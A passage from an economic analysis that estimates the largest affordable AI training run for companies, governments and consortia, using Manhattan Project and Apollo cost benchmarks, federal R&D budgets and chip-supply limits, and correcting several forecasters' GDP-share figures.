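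Cotra's figure for 2025 was therefore about right, and spending has probably passed the forecast since. The lower ends of these ranges seem more likely, because they use OpenAI's own final-run share, and a company at the frontier has to try more ideas than one that can copy. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, reports a less accurate forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested in 2023 that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025. Meyer also describes an extrapolation by Epoch AI in which costs roughly triple each year and reach $140 billion in 2030. Working backwards at that rate gives $1.7 billion for 2026, close to the lower end of the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic.

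### From capital expenditure to the price of one run

Alphabet's accounts help to explain the gap between capital expenditure of $200 billion and a few billion dollars for final runs. According to Fitzgerald, about 65% of its recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35% on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The table shows how $200 billion of such investment translates into spending on final runs. It assumes that data centres last 20 years on average and bases running costs on Epoch AI's estimate of $0.9 billion a year for a data centre that costs $38 billion to build.

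| Step | Assumption | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Wear on servers | $130 billion over 6 years | $21.7 billion |
| Wear on data centres | $70 billion over 20 years | $3.5 billion |
| Running costs | 2.4% of the purchase price | $4.7 billion |
| Total cost of use | | $30 billion |
| Used by Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI developer | About half | $15 billion |
| Used for research and development | Half, as at OpenAI | $7.5 billion |
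| Used in final runs | 9.6–22.6% | $0.7–1.7 billion |

Less than 1% of the original outlay reaches the final runs in a given year. Alphabet also has hardware from earlier years. If its spending had doubled every year, as it roughly did between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, its earlier purchases would together equal this year's, and the estimate with them included would be $1.4–3.4 billion. That is close to the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, but partly because the last steps of the calculations use the same shares.

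The price also depends on who owns the computers. OpenAI rents nearly all of its capacity, which grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. If it averaged 1.25 gigawatts, the $16 billion bill comes to about $13 billion per gigawatt, a third of the cost of building that capacity. The owner's annual cost in the table is only 15% of the building cost, so a run on rented hardware can cost more than twice as much as the same run on a company's own machines.

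A company could put all its computers into one run. If Alphabet's whole fleet cost $400 billion, twice this year's purchases, using every machine for a year would cost Alphabet about $60 billion (0.2% of US GDP), or $135 billion (0.4%) at OpenAI's rental rate. A three-month run would cost a quarter as much. A company would need hardware worth $0.9–2.1 trillion to spend $310 billion on a one-year run, or $3.7–8.3 trillion to spend it in three months. Even $0.9 trillion is more than all five companies together plan to invest in 2026, before allowing for limits on chips and power.

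AI investment across the industry can pass 1% of GDP while the largest training run remains at about a hundredth of Cotra's ceiling. Epoch AI expects total AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of gross world product. The largest run, at $2–4.5 billion, is nearer to 0.01% of US GDP. The gap is this large partly because several companies share the investment and the hardware lasts for years. The five developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and they needed much of that to serve their users.

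### The growth rate and the level

If the funder is a single company, the growth rate in Cotra's forecast is easier to justify than the spending ceiling. But the forecast assumes that spending doubles every two years, which is much too slow at present. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's spending on computation triples every year and Anthropic's quadruples, which means doubling about every six to eight months.

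Part of this growth comes from taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, which cannot go on for long. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. To keep quadrupling it, capital expenditure would then have to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

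The large technology companies have been raising capital expenditure by about 70% a year, but that spending has now reached the level of their operating cash flow. A company that cannot keep adding debt must eventually limit its spending growth to the growth of its cash flow. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 29% in the latest year, a rate that doubles it every 2.7 years, close to the doubling time of two to two and a half years in Cotra's forecast. One good year at one company is weak evidence, but it suggests that Cotra's rate is reasonable for the period after the current surge.

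The level of Cotra's ceiling, 1% of GDP, is harder to defend. A company could in principle borrow enough to exceed it, but its existing computers would support a run of only $60–135 billion, and the rational-firm example gives a lower figure unless the developer keeps its lead for more than a year. About $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, seems a reasonable central estimate of what one company could spend on a final run today if the run were its top priority. If that amount grew by 29% a year while GDP grew by 3%, it would reach 1% of GDP in about five years. Most of the extra cash would have to come from AI itself, so a company could probably afford Cotra's ceiling only after less capable systems had become enormously profitable.

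## What a national government can spend

A national government can tax and borrow, so unlike a company it does not have to wait for AI to become profitable before spending 1% of GDP on a training run. The evidence that a government would do so comes from the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each cost about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year. Forecasters have quoted figures as high as 3.6% for these projects, mostly because they measured different things.

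### What Manhattan and Apollo cost

The most useful comparison comes from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a 2009 Congressional Research Service report by Deborah Stine. In the table below, federal outlays are everything the US government spends in a year.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo programme |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–46 (5 years) | 1960–73 (14 years) |
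| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Average per year in 2008 dollars | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| Peak share of federal outlays | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The Manhattan and Apollo projects took the same share of GDP at their peaks, but Apollo took a larger share of the federal budget because federal spending had fallen relative to GDP. The figures imply that federal outlays were about 40% of GDP in Manhattan's peak year and 18% in Apollo's.

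Neither project stayed at its peak for long. Manhattan's total comes to about 1% of one year's GDP, or 0.2% a year over five years. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives a newer and higher total for Apollo of $25.8 billion, which includes $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Without those, the total is $20.6 billion, close to Stine's figure. Dreier, who compiled the society's data, calculates that a project with the same share of the 2020 economy would have cost $655 billion. That is about 3.1% of one year's GDP, or again about 0.2% a year on average.

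Including the missing overhead also raises Apollo's peak a little. In 1966 the programme received $3.0 billion, or 0.37% of the $815 billion GDP. If that figure omits the same proportion of overhead as the total does, the true amount was about $4.0 billion, or 0.49%. Apollo's peak therefore seems to have been 0.4–0.5% of GDP.

### Why forecasters' figures disagree

Several writers besides Carey and Cotra have used these projects as benchmarks for AI. Lohn and Musser's *AI and Compute* (2022) compares Apollo with the rising cost of training runs. Berg and Ho's Epoch AI newsletter, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), estimates what a national project of similar size could buy. The projects also appear in an article on the security and policy site Lawfare and in a list of historical spending booms in Tunguz's post on an investor's blog, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*

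| Source | Manhattan, % of GDP | Apollo, % of GDP | What the figures measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service | 0.4 | 0.4 | Peak year |
| Lawfare | 0.4 | 0.4 | Peak year, presented as the usual annual rate |
| Berg and Ho | 0.4 | 0.8 | Peak year, with all of NASA counted for Apollo |
| Carey | 1 | 0.5 | Manhattan's cost over three years, treated as annual; all of NASA in 1966 |
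| Tunguz | 0.9 | 0.7 | Probably Manhattan's whole cost; probably all of NASA |
| Cotra | 1.7 | 3.6 | Totals over five years and over four peak years |
| Lohn and Musser | – | 2.2 | Share of federal outlays, labelled as GDP |

The figures for the Manhattan Project differ mainly because they cover different periods. Carey's 1% is a three-year cost, which averages a third of a percent a year. Tunguz probably also mistakes the total cost for a one-year cost. He gives 0.9% for 1945 alongside a cost of $36 billion in 2025 dollars, but TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) gives roughly that amount for the entire project.

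For Apollo, the main difference is between spending on the programme and spending by NASA as a whole. Carey divides NASA's $4.5 billion for 1966 by GDP to get about 0.5%, although a third of that money went to activities other than Apollo. Berg and Ho say their 0.8% covers all of NASA, but it implies a budget of $6.5 billion. Missing overhead would also explain most of the gap between $4.5 billion and $6.5 billion. Raising the $4.5 billion by a third, as with Apollo's total, gives $6.0 billion, or 0.73% of GDP, which is close to both Berg and Ho's figure and Tunguz's.

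Cotra's figures are totals, so they should be higher than the annual ones, but they are still too high. Manhattan's 1.7% would require about $3.7 billion, but the project cost $2.2 billion. Apollo's 3.6% over four years averages 0.9% a year, more than Berg and Ho give for all of NASA at its peak. The 3.6% total also exceeds the 3.1% that Apollo cost over all fourteen years. Hadshar quotes the two percentages without explaining how they were derived, so the source of the discrepancy is unclear.

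Lohn and Musser mistakenly put Apollo's annual cost at 2.2% of GDP. Their endnote cites Stine's comparison, which gives 2.2% as Apollo's share of federal outlays and 0.4% as its share of GDP. As a result, they calculate the equivalent in the 2021 economy as about $450 billion a year, when the correct figure is about $82 billion.

These corrections move Cotra's ceiling of 1% of GDP from somewhere in the middle of the range based on Apollo to the very top. Four years at Apollo's overhead-adjusted peak would cost about 2% of a year's GDP, and the Manhattan Project cost about 1%. If the final run takes 10–50% of a project's budget, as Cotra assumes, it would cost 0.2–1.0% of GDP based on Apollo and 0.1–0.5% based on Manhattan.

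### A trend that was due to pass US GDP in 2026

Lohn and Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined how long OpenAI's 2018 trend could last. They put the trend at a doubling of training computation every 3.4 months. At Google's public rates for its AI chips, they priced the computation at about $450 per petaFLOPS-day, which is the work of a computer that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. Following the trend to the end of 2021 would have required a run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, costing more than $450 million.

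If prices stayed constant, the cost would also double every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser compared this cost with four benchmarks. The first two were the National Ignition Facility, an American laser laboratory for fusion research, and the search for the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle.

| Benchmark | Cost | Date when the trend would pass it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
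| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of Apollo, as they calculated it | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | | June 2026 |

Cheaper computation would have only slightly delayed the date when training costs on this trend exceed US GDP. If the computation available per dollar doubled every four years, the date would move from June to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date would be May 2027, and even if it doubled every year, the date would still fall before the end of the decade. The supply of chips would have become a limit sooner, because by December 2025 training one model would have required every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

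The mistake about Apollo has little effect on these dates. At $82 billion instead of $450 billion, the benchmark is 5.5 times lower, or about two and a half doublings, so the trend would have passed it in early 2024, about eight months sooner. The mistake would matter much more if the $450 billion were used as a spending ceiling.

Lohn and Musser did not expect any of this to happen. They presented the dates as a reason to think the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already, and they were right. GPT-3 used 3,600 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, compared with 20,000 on the trend line. A model with a trillion parameters, for which Nvidia researchers had published a training plan, would have cost about $19 million. If released in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend.

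Actual spending then fell further behind the trend. In 2023, when the trend passed the cost of the Higgs search, the most expensive known training run cost less than $100 million, according to Epoch AI's estimates in Hadshar. The trend projected that the cost of a run would pass US GDP in 2026. The largest run of that year is estimated at $2–4.5 billion, about the cost of the National Ignition Facility, which the trend reached four years earlier.

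Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would follow. They expected developers to rely less on ever-larger runs and more on better algorithms and specialised applications. Algorithms did improve quickly, but budgets for the largest runs also kept growing two- to threefold a year. At 2.5-fold growth, the largest run will cost more than the Higgs search by about 2028. That is five years after the projected date, so it arguably falls outside the "near term" in which they thought such spending improbable.

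### The ceiling in 2026 dollars

The table below converts the three percentages of GDP that forecasters most often use into dollars, based on US GDP of about $31 trillion. The last column multiplies the five-year total by Cotra's range for the final run's share.

| Share of GDP | Per year | Over five years | Final run at 10–50% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (peak of either project) | $124 billion | $620 billion | $62–310 billion |
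| 0.8% (peak of NASA) | $248 billion | $1.24 trillion | $124–620 billion |
| 1% (Cotra's ceiling, read as a yearly rate) | $310 billion | $1.55 trillion | $155–775 billion |

The five-year totals leave out economic growth, which would add about 6% at Cotra's rate of 3% a year. They are also based on a government sustaining the peak rate of spending, which neither precedent did. Scaled to today's economy, the Manhattan Project would cost about $300 billion in total and Apollo about $970 billion. A single training run at Cotra's ceiling would therefore take as large a share of the economy as the entire Manhattan Project.

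The first row is the best supported, though it assumes a generous duration. The final run would probably get less than half of the project's money. At the shares that Denain and Wu found, a $620 billion project would pay for a final run of $60–140 billion, about what one large technology company could spend today if it made the run its top priority. A government that took over the companies' staff and results might avoid some of the experimenting and so spend a larger share on the final run. But on the historical record alone, a state in peacetime would not have a much higher ceiling than the richest companies.

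A government that bought its own chips would spend more on hardware than a single training run uses up. Berg and Ho imagine a project that invests $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion in all, with 80% going on hardware, and then trains one model for 100 days. If the chips last four years, the run uses up about 7% of their life, worth $40 billion, or 0.13% of GDP. The project costs more than 2% of a year's GDP, but the cost of the run is far below Cotra's ceiling. The government could then use the chips to train other models or rent the chips out.

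Berg and Ho take their budget from the same precedents. They assume ample investment and political support in order to study the physical obstacles, so their budget is not evidence that a government would spend that much.

### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

The government may have been willing to pay much more for a bomb and a Moon landing than Manhattan and Apollo cost. The first estimate for Manhattan was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project eventually cost fifteen times as much over a longer period. According to the Congressional Research Service, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" in February 1944, without knowing what the money was for. The Planetary Society writes that Apollo "had the money it needed when it needed it". If money was not the constraint in either case, 0.4% of GDP is closer to a lower bound on what the government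 would spend than to a ceiling.

This is a good argument, and it applies more strongly to AI. A lunar programme has little use for extra money once it has enough rockets, whereas an AI developer can nearly always use more computation. Two governments racing to build the same system could each keep enlarging the training run until they came close to their real limits. We can't infer those limits from either precedent.

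Wartime spending gives a sense of how much a state can mobilise in total, but it is a poor guide to the ceiling for a single project, because a country at war also has to pay for everything else it needs to fight. Tunguz puts American spending on the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP in 1944, which would be nearly $12 trillion a year today. The Manhattan Project was part of that war effort and had top priority, but it took only about 1% of federal outlays at its peak.

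Nuclear weapons after 1945 are a better comparison, because they were a single technology that a rival was also pursuing. Carey puts spending on them at 4.5% of GDP for several years, equivalent to about $1.4 trillion a year now. He multiplies their average share of defence spending from 1947 to 1952 (30%) by defence's share of GDP in 1952 (15%). Defence took a smaller share of GDP in the late 1940s than in 1952, during the Korean War, so 4.5% is probably too high for the whole period. The money also paid for factories and an arsenal. The equivalent for AI would be everything a state spends on chips, data centres and military systems, and the largest training run would be a small part of that.

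Even so, if a government spent 4.5% of GDP on AI for one year and 22% of that went to a single run, the run would cost about 1% of GDP. Cotra's ceiling is therefore plausible for a state that gives AI the priority the United States gave nuclear weapons in the early 1950s, a much larger commitment than Apollo.

Comparing Apollo with Artemis, NASA's present Moon programme, gives some idea of how much difference a rival makes to spending. In 2025 dollars, Apollo cost about $290 billion up to its first landing, and Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, expects Artemis to have spent roughly $105 billion by the same point. Because the economy has grown so much since Apollo, Artemis costs a sixth as much or less as a share of the economy. Some of the saving must come from already knowing how to land people on the Moon, so a factor of six overstates the effect of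 rivalry. The comparison still suggests that the goal alone will not lead a government to spend on the scale of Apollo.

### Reasons to expect a lower one

People remember the Manhattan and Apollo programmes because they were so large. After the oil crises of the 1970s, the United States also made energy research a national priority, and President Carter called the crisis the greatest challenge the country would face in his listeners' lifetimes, apart from preventing war. Yet federal spending on energy technology peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share that Manhattan and Apollo each reached. Stine points to several differences that might explain this. The threat was mostly economic, the programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and the intended customers were private companies, whereas the government itself was the customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket.

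AI falls between these cases. Armed forces and intelligence agencies want it, but most of its users are private, and private investors are already paying for it. TechRadar cites an estimate by the investment firm Bridgewater that four companies could spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. That would be 2.1% of US GDP, or about five times the peak share for Manhattan or Apollo. A government that can buy access to the companies' models has less reason to finance its own training run. A public project would make more sense if the companies could no longer afford the next run, or if the government did not want them to control it.

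Current public budgets are far below the ceiling. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal R&D Funding, by Budget Function* (2026) covers federal funding for all research and development, including buildings and equipment.

| Federal research and development | 2024, actual | 2025, preliminary | 2026, proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National defence | $105.7 billion | $96.7 billion | $93.4 billion |
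| Health | $47.2 billion | $46.6 billion | $30.0 billion |
| General science and basic research | $15.7 billion | $14.6 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Space | $10.2 billion | $10.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Energy | $6.1 billion | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| All functions, including those not listed | $199.3 billion | $188.6 billion | $153.7 billion |

The figures classify spending by purpose rather than technology, so AI has no category of its own. Their total is still an upper limit on what federal research budgets could be spending on AI computation. The 2026 proposal for all federal research and development is about 0.5% of GDP. A $310 billion training run would cost twice that amount, or thirty times the budget for general science. Matching the Manhattan Project's peak would take $124 billion a year, four-fifths of the proposed total.

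The limit is approximate. The defence figure leaves out about $55 billion in the Pentagon's development accounts, mostly for upgrading systems already in service. Adding it brings the total to $209 billion, or 0.7% of GDP. An agency can also rent computers with money that does not count as research. Still, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds the Pentagon's most speculative technology, would get $4.6 billion for 2026 under the proposal, and the largest commercial training run that year may cost nearly as much.

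A government's existing research budget is weak evidence of what it would do in an emergency, since the Manhattan Project did not grow out of a large research budget. The budget is more useful for judging how abruptly policy would have to change. A company can reach a $100 billion training run by expanding what it already does, whereas the US government would have to start a programme nearly as large as its entire research budget.

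China, the other obvious candidate, has an economy roughly two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, so 0.4% of its GDP is around $80 billion a year and 1% is around $200 billion. Market rates are the right ones for chips bought abroad. Domestic chips, construction and salaries may cost less in China, so the same share of GDP could buy a larger project than these dollar figures suggest.

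## What a consortium can spend

A company would have to borrow very heavily to put 1% of US GDP into one training run, and a government would have to want the result more than it wanted a Moon landing. Several funders might manage it together. "Consortium" can mean three different arrangements, and each needs its own base for the ceiling:

- **Companies that pool money for one run.** The ceiling is a fraction of what the members can raise between them from cash, cash flow and borrowing. Companies cannot tax anyone, so GDP is the wrong base.
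- **A company and its national government.** The ceiling is a fraction of national GDP, because the government can draw on the whole economy.
- **Several states acting together.** The ceiling is a fraction of the members' combined GDP, which reaches gross world product if every country joins.

### The pooled ceiling

The same formula works for all of them:

ceiling = (R₁ × s₁ + R₂ × s₂ + …) × d.

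R is a member's resources and s is the share it would commit to the final run of its own project. The last term, d, is a coordination factor that adjusts the total for the effect of pooling, which nobody has measured for AI. If members give a joint project only 60% of what they would give their own, d is 0.6, a coordination discount of 40%. If sharing the risk makes them willing to give more, d can be greater than 1.

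Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which charts the October forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts 2026 GDP at $32.64 trillion for the US and $128 trillion for the world. One percent of US GDP is therefore $326 billion, slightly more than the $310 billion for a $31 trillion economy. The table applies Cotra's 1% to the G7 (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) and to the world. For the companies, it uses the estimate that one large technology company could spend about $100 billion on a final run that was its top priority.

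| Group | Resources | Commitment to the final run | Ceiling if d = 1 | Multiple of the US ceiling | Discount that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | $32.6 trillion GDP | 1% | $326 billion | 1.0 | – |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Cash, cash flow and debt | $100 billion each | $400 billion | 1.2 | 18% |
| G7 | $55.5 trillion GDP | 1% | $555 billion | 1.7 | 41% |
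| World | $128.0 trillion GDP | 1% | $1,280 billion | 3.9 | 75% |

Moving from US GDP to world product therefore raises the ceiling almost fourfold, or by about two doublings, if the committed share stays at 1%. The gain disappears if the share falls to about a quarter of 1%. Even that share looks high for an international project. By comparison, American spending on energy technology, a declared national priority, peaked at 0.1% of GDP a year.

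Smaller groups have much less room for coordination losses. If Japan joined the United States, the ceiling would rise from $326 billion to $370 billion, but a 12% discount for those losses would cancel the increase. A new member raises the ceiling only if it adds proportionally more to the group's resources than it takes away by making coordination harder. The United States therefore seems to have little reason to want a partner for the money alone.

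### Four companies

The four companies in the table expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). This is 2.2–2.3% of US GDP. Fitzgerald puts the companies' third-quarter spending at more than $210 billion, up 84% on a year earlier.

Only a small part of this money would reach a joint run. Suppose the companies diverted half of it, about $365 billion a year, to a joint AI project. If the final run received 9.6–22.6% of the project's money, the range Denain and Wu found, each year's contribution would provide $35–82 billion for that run.

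The $400 billion in the table assumes a far larger effort. If the final run took 20% of the budget, the whole project would cost $2 trillion. The four companies could conceivably pay for a run at 1% of US GDP, but the project would cost about as much as their capital expenditure over their entire history, which Fitzgerald puts at just over $2 trillion. The estimate is also generous to Meta, whose capital budget is the smallest of the four.

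### A company and a government

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program were already partnerships in practice, since the government paid private contractors to build much of the equipment. A company that brings only its staff and know-how to a public project therefore doesn't raise the spending ceiling, which remains the fraction of GDP that the government would spend.

If the company also brings $100 billion of its own, the ceiling rises from $326 billion to $426 billion, though a 23% discount would cancel the gain. Adding the company's money is right only if the 1% refers to public money alone. If the 1% covers everything a country would devote to the project, it already includes the company's contribution, and adding the $100 billion counts it twice.

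A government could also guarantee the company's debt, which costs nothing at first. Broadcom's backing lowers the interest on Anthropic's chip debt by up to 2.75 percentage points. A company would have to borrow roughly $900 billion for a run at 1% of GDP, and a 2.75-point reduction on that debt would save about $25 billion a year. A guarantee would still use some of the state's financial capacity, because taxpayers would owe the lenders if the run failed and the company could not repay.

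### Several states

The world ceiling of $1.28 trillion requires every country to commit 1% of its GDP, which is unrealistic because much of the world is too poor to spend that much on a training run. Suppose instead that the United States and China each commit 1%, the other advanced economies 0.5%, and all remaining countries 0.1%.

| Members | Combined GDP | Share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
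| United States and China | $54.2 trillion | 1% | $542 billion |
| Other advanced economies | $41.6 trillion | 0.5% | $208 billion |
| All other countries | $32.2 trillion | 0.1% | $32 billion |
| World | $128.0 trillion | 0.61% | $782 billion |

The ceiling falls from 3.9 times the American one to 2.4 times, before any coordination discount. More than two-thirds of the money comes from two countries competing with each other in AI. Without China, the same shares give $567 billion, almost exactly what the G7 would raise at 1%.

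A consortium's spending ceiling also depends on which exchange rates are used. The IMF's April *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output for 2026 as $126 trillion at market rates but $223 trillion at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. By the second measure, the world economy is nearly seven times the size of America's. Market rates are again the better guide to spending on imported chips.

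Growth matters less. The IMF expects US output to grow by 1.8% in 2031 and world output, at market rates, by 2.4%. If that gap lasted for 20 years, world output would rise from 3.9 to 4.4 times US output. Both rates are below the 3% that Cotra assumed, so a ceiling tied to either economy would rise more slowly than in the 2020 forecast.

Countries that could not pay for a run alone have the most to gain from pooling. A $326 billion run would cost Britain 7.6% of its GDP. The six G7 members other than the United States could together spend $228 billion, or 1% of their combined GDP of $22.8 trillion. After a 40% discount they would still have $137 billion, which is in the range one large American company might spend. Such a consortium would add another funder near the frontier but would not raise the world's highest spending ceiling.

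### Why members would commit less

A joint training run can destroy the return its members expect from it. If four companies each received the finished model, they would sell nearly identical services and compete away the profits. They could avoid this by agreeing on prices, or by letting one member sell the model and pay the others, but either arrangement would risk an antitrust case.

States face a different problem, because a country might enjoy much of the benefit without paying. Suppose the benefits of a transformative system spread across the world in proportion to GDP. The United States would receive about 25 cents of each dollar of benefit and Japan about 3 cents. An extra dollar from the American government would have to create $3.90 of benefit worldwide before the United States came out ahead, and an extra dollar from Japan would have to create about $29. A treaty can help by making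 each contribution conditional on the others, but every member would still have a reason to negotiate a low share.

Members of a consortium may find it harder to agree on control than on money. The data centre has to be in some country, and whoever holds the finished model can refuse to share it. Britain and Canada were junior partners in the Manhattan Project, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 largely cut them off from American nuclear knowledge, and Britain went on to build its own bomb. A government aware of this history would pay less for a share in a project based in another country. Cotra would have applied a lower percentage to gross world product for a similar reason.

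The size of the discount is mostly guesswork. One example of a large international project is the search for the Higgs boson, which Lohn and Musser used as a benchmark. It ran mainly through CERN, a particle-physics laboratory funded by a group of mostly European states. Its total cost of $13.25 billion is about 0.06% of the European Union's present GDP of $22.8 trillion, whereas the Manhattan Project cost about 1% of a year's American GDP. Most of that difference probably has to do with urgency, since no country feared that a rival would find the Higgs boson first.

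### Why they might commit more

The argument on the other side is about risk. Suppose a project costs $800 billion and has a 25% chance of returning $4 trillion. Its expected return is $1 trillion, so the project is worth funding on average. A company worth $3 trillion that paid for it alone would have a 75% chance of falling to $2.2 trillion and a 25% chance of rising to $6.2 trillion. If four such companies split the cost and the proceeds equally, each would fall to $2.8 trillion or rise to $3.8 trillion.

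Under one standard rule, cautious investors judge a gamble by its average effect on the logarithm of wealth, so halving your money is as bad as doubling it is good. By this rule, funding the project alone is as bad for the company as a certain loss of 5% of its value, while funding a quarter of it is as good as a certain gain of 0.7%. Each of the four companies would therefore refuse to fund the project alone but agree to split it with the others, so pooling raises the amount they would commit from zero to $800 billion.

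This fits Cotra's expectation that limited capital would hold companies back. The argument is less persuasive for shareholders than for managers and lenders, because an investor who owns all four companies through an index fund has already spread the risk and gains little from a joint venture.

Companies could also stop duplicating each other's research. In the $2 trillion example, four separate projects would together spend $1.6 trillion on experiments, staff and data, and $100 billion each on a final run. If a shared research programme twice the size of one project's could replace all four, it would cost $800 billion and leave $1.2 trillion for a single final run. The coordination factor would be 3. That is surely too optimistic, since a bigger run needs more preparation and nobody knows how much the companies' secret experiments overlap. But even a modest saving could offset a fairly steep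 discount.

A consortium of all the leading developers could afford a larger run but, like a secure monopolist, would have less reason to hurry. Competition from outside the consortium, such as from China, would restore some of the urgency.

The coordination factor could be above or below 1 for companies, but it seems more likely to be well below 1 for a large group of states. The United States can bear the risk of a $326 billion project alone, so it would gain little from sharing the risk, and it would lose a good deal of control.

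### What existing ventures pay for

Existing joint ventures pay for infrastructure. In January 2025, OpenAI, the investment group SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture that plans to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. At $125 billion a year, the plan would take about the same share of US GDP as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. Even if all $500 billion of equipment were ready at once and OpenAI used every machine for three months, that training run would cost only about $19 billion at an owner's costs, or $42 billion at the rates OpenAI has been paying, roughly 0.1% of GDP.

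In February 2025, the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Companies and researchers would share the machines. The fund equals about 0.1% of the European Union's GDP.

Sharing hardware avoids most of the difficulties above. Members can divide up the machine time, train their own models and keep the results, and lenders can repossess the hardware. The preference for infrastructure is therefore some evidence that funders would steeply discount a joint training run. The evidence is weak so far because the largest run of 2026 probably cost only $2–4.5 billion, and no leading developer has needed partners to pay for a run.

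## Whether more money buys more computation

Cotra's forecast multiplies spending by the number of FLOP a dollar buys at market prices, so a funder with ten times the budget gets ten times the computation. That holds for a buyer too small to affect the market, but a funder that spent 1% of US GDP on one training run might need more AI chips than exist.

Chips are usually counted in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, released in 2022, that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, will hold 1.82 million H100 equivalents when complete and cost $58 billion, or about $32,000 each. A year-long run costing $310 billion needs hardware worth $0.9–2.1 trillion, which at that price is 28–66 million H100 equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports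 that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the total will reach about 52 million by the end of 2026. The run would then need at least half of the world's AI chips, and possibly more than all of them. A three-month run also costing $310 billion would need two to five times the world's supply.

### When factories cannot make more chips

How much computation a large new funder gets for its money depends on how quickly production responds. Suppose existing buyers spend M dollars a year on chips and keep doing so, a new funder brings D dollars a year, and each 1% rise in price brings out ε% more chips. The price then rises by a factor of

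((M + D) ÷ M)^(1 ÷ (1 + ε)).

Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's figures, an annual rate of $240 billion. If a funder adds $200 billion a year and factories cannot make any more chips (ε = 0), the price rises by 83%. The funder then gets 55% as many chips as it would have at the old price, all of them at the expense of other buyers. If output rises in proportion to price (ε = 1), the price rises by 35% and the funder gets 74% as many.

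Demand from AI companies is already raising prices, even without a government in the market. The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying more capacity. AI demand also raised memory prices for makers of phones, cars and games consoles in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

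A rich funder can outbid other industries for some components but not for others. An AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging joins them. Epoch AI finds that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. A state could outbid phone makers for logic dies. One customer has dominated advanced production before. In 2023, Apple took around 90% of the most advanced output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all AI chips. But packaging and memory have almost no buyers outside AI, so more money would mostly move those components from one AI company to another until suppliers built new plants.

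Suppliers do add capacity. TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since then. Cotra's spending path, which doubles every two years, requires much slower growth. A forecast can therefore reasonably assume the going price for a funder whose budget grows steadily over a decade or two, but not for a government that decides to spend 1% of GDP next year.

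### A national project by the end of 2027

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated the largest training run that a US national project could complete by the end of 2027. To the budget of $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it for hardware, and the 100-day run, they add the assumption that each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, so three years of investment buy as much as 3.99 years at the first year's prices. A dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and halving the precision to 8 bits doubles the speed. They assume that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to

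0.8 × 3.99 × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

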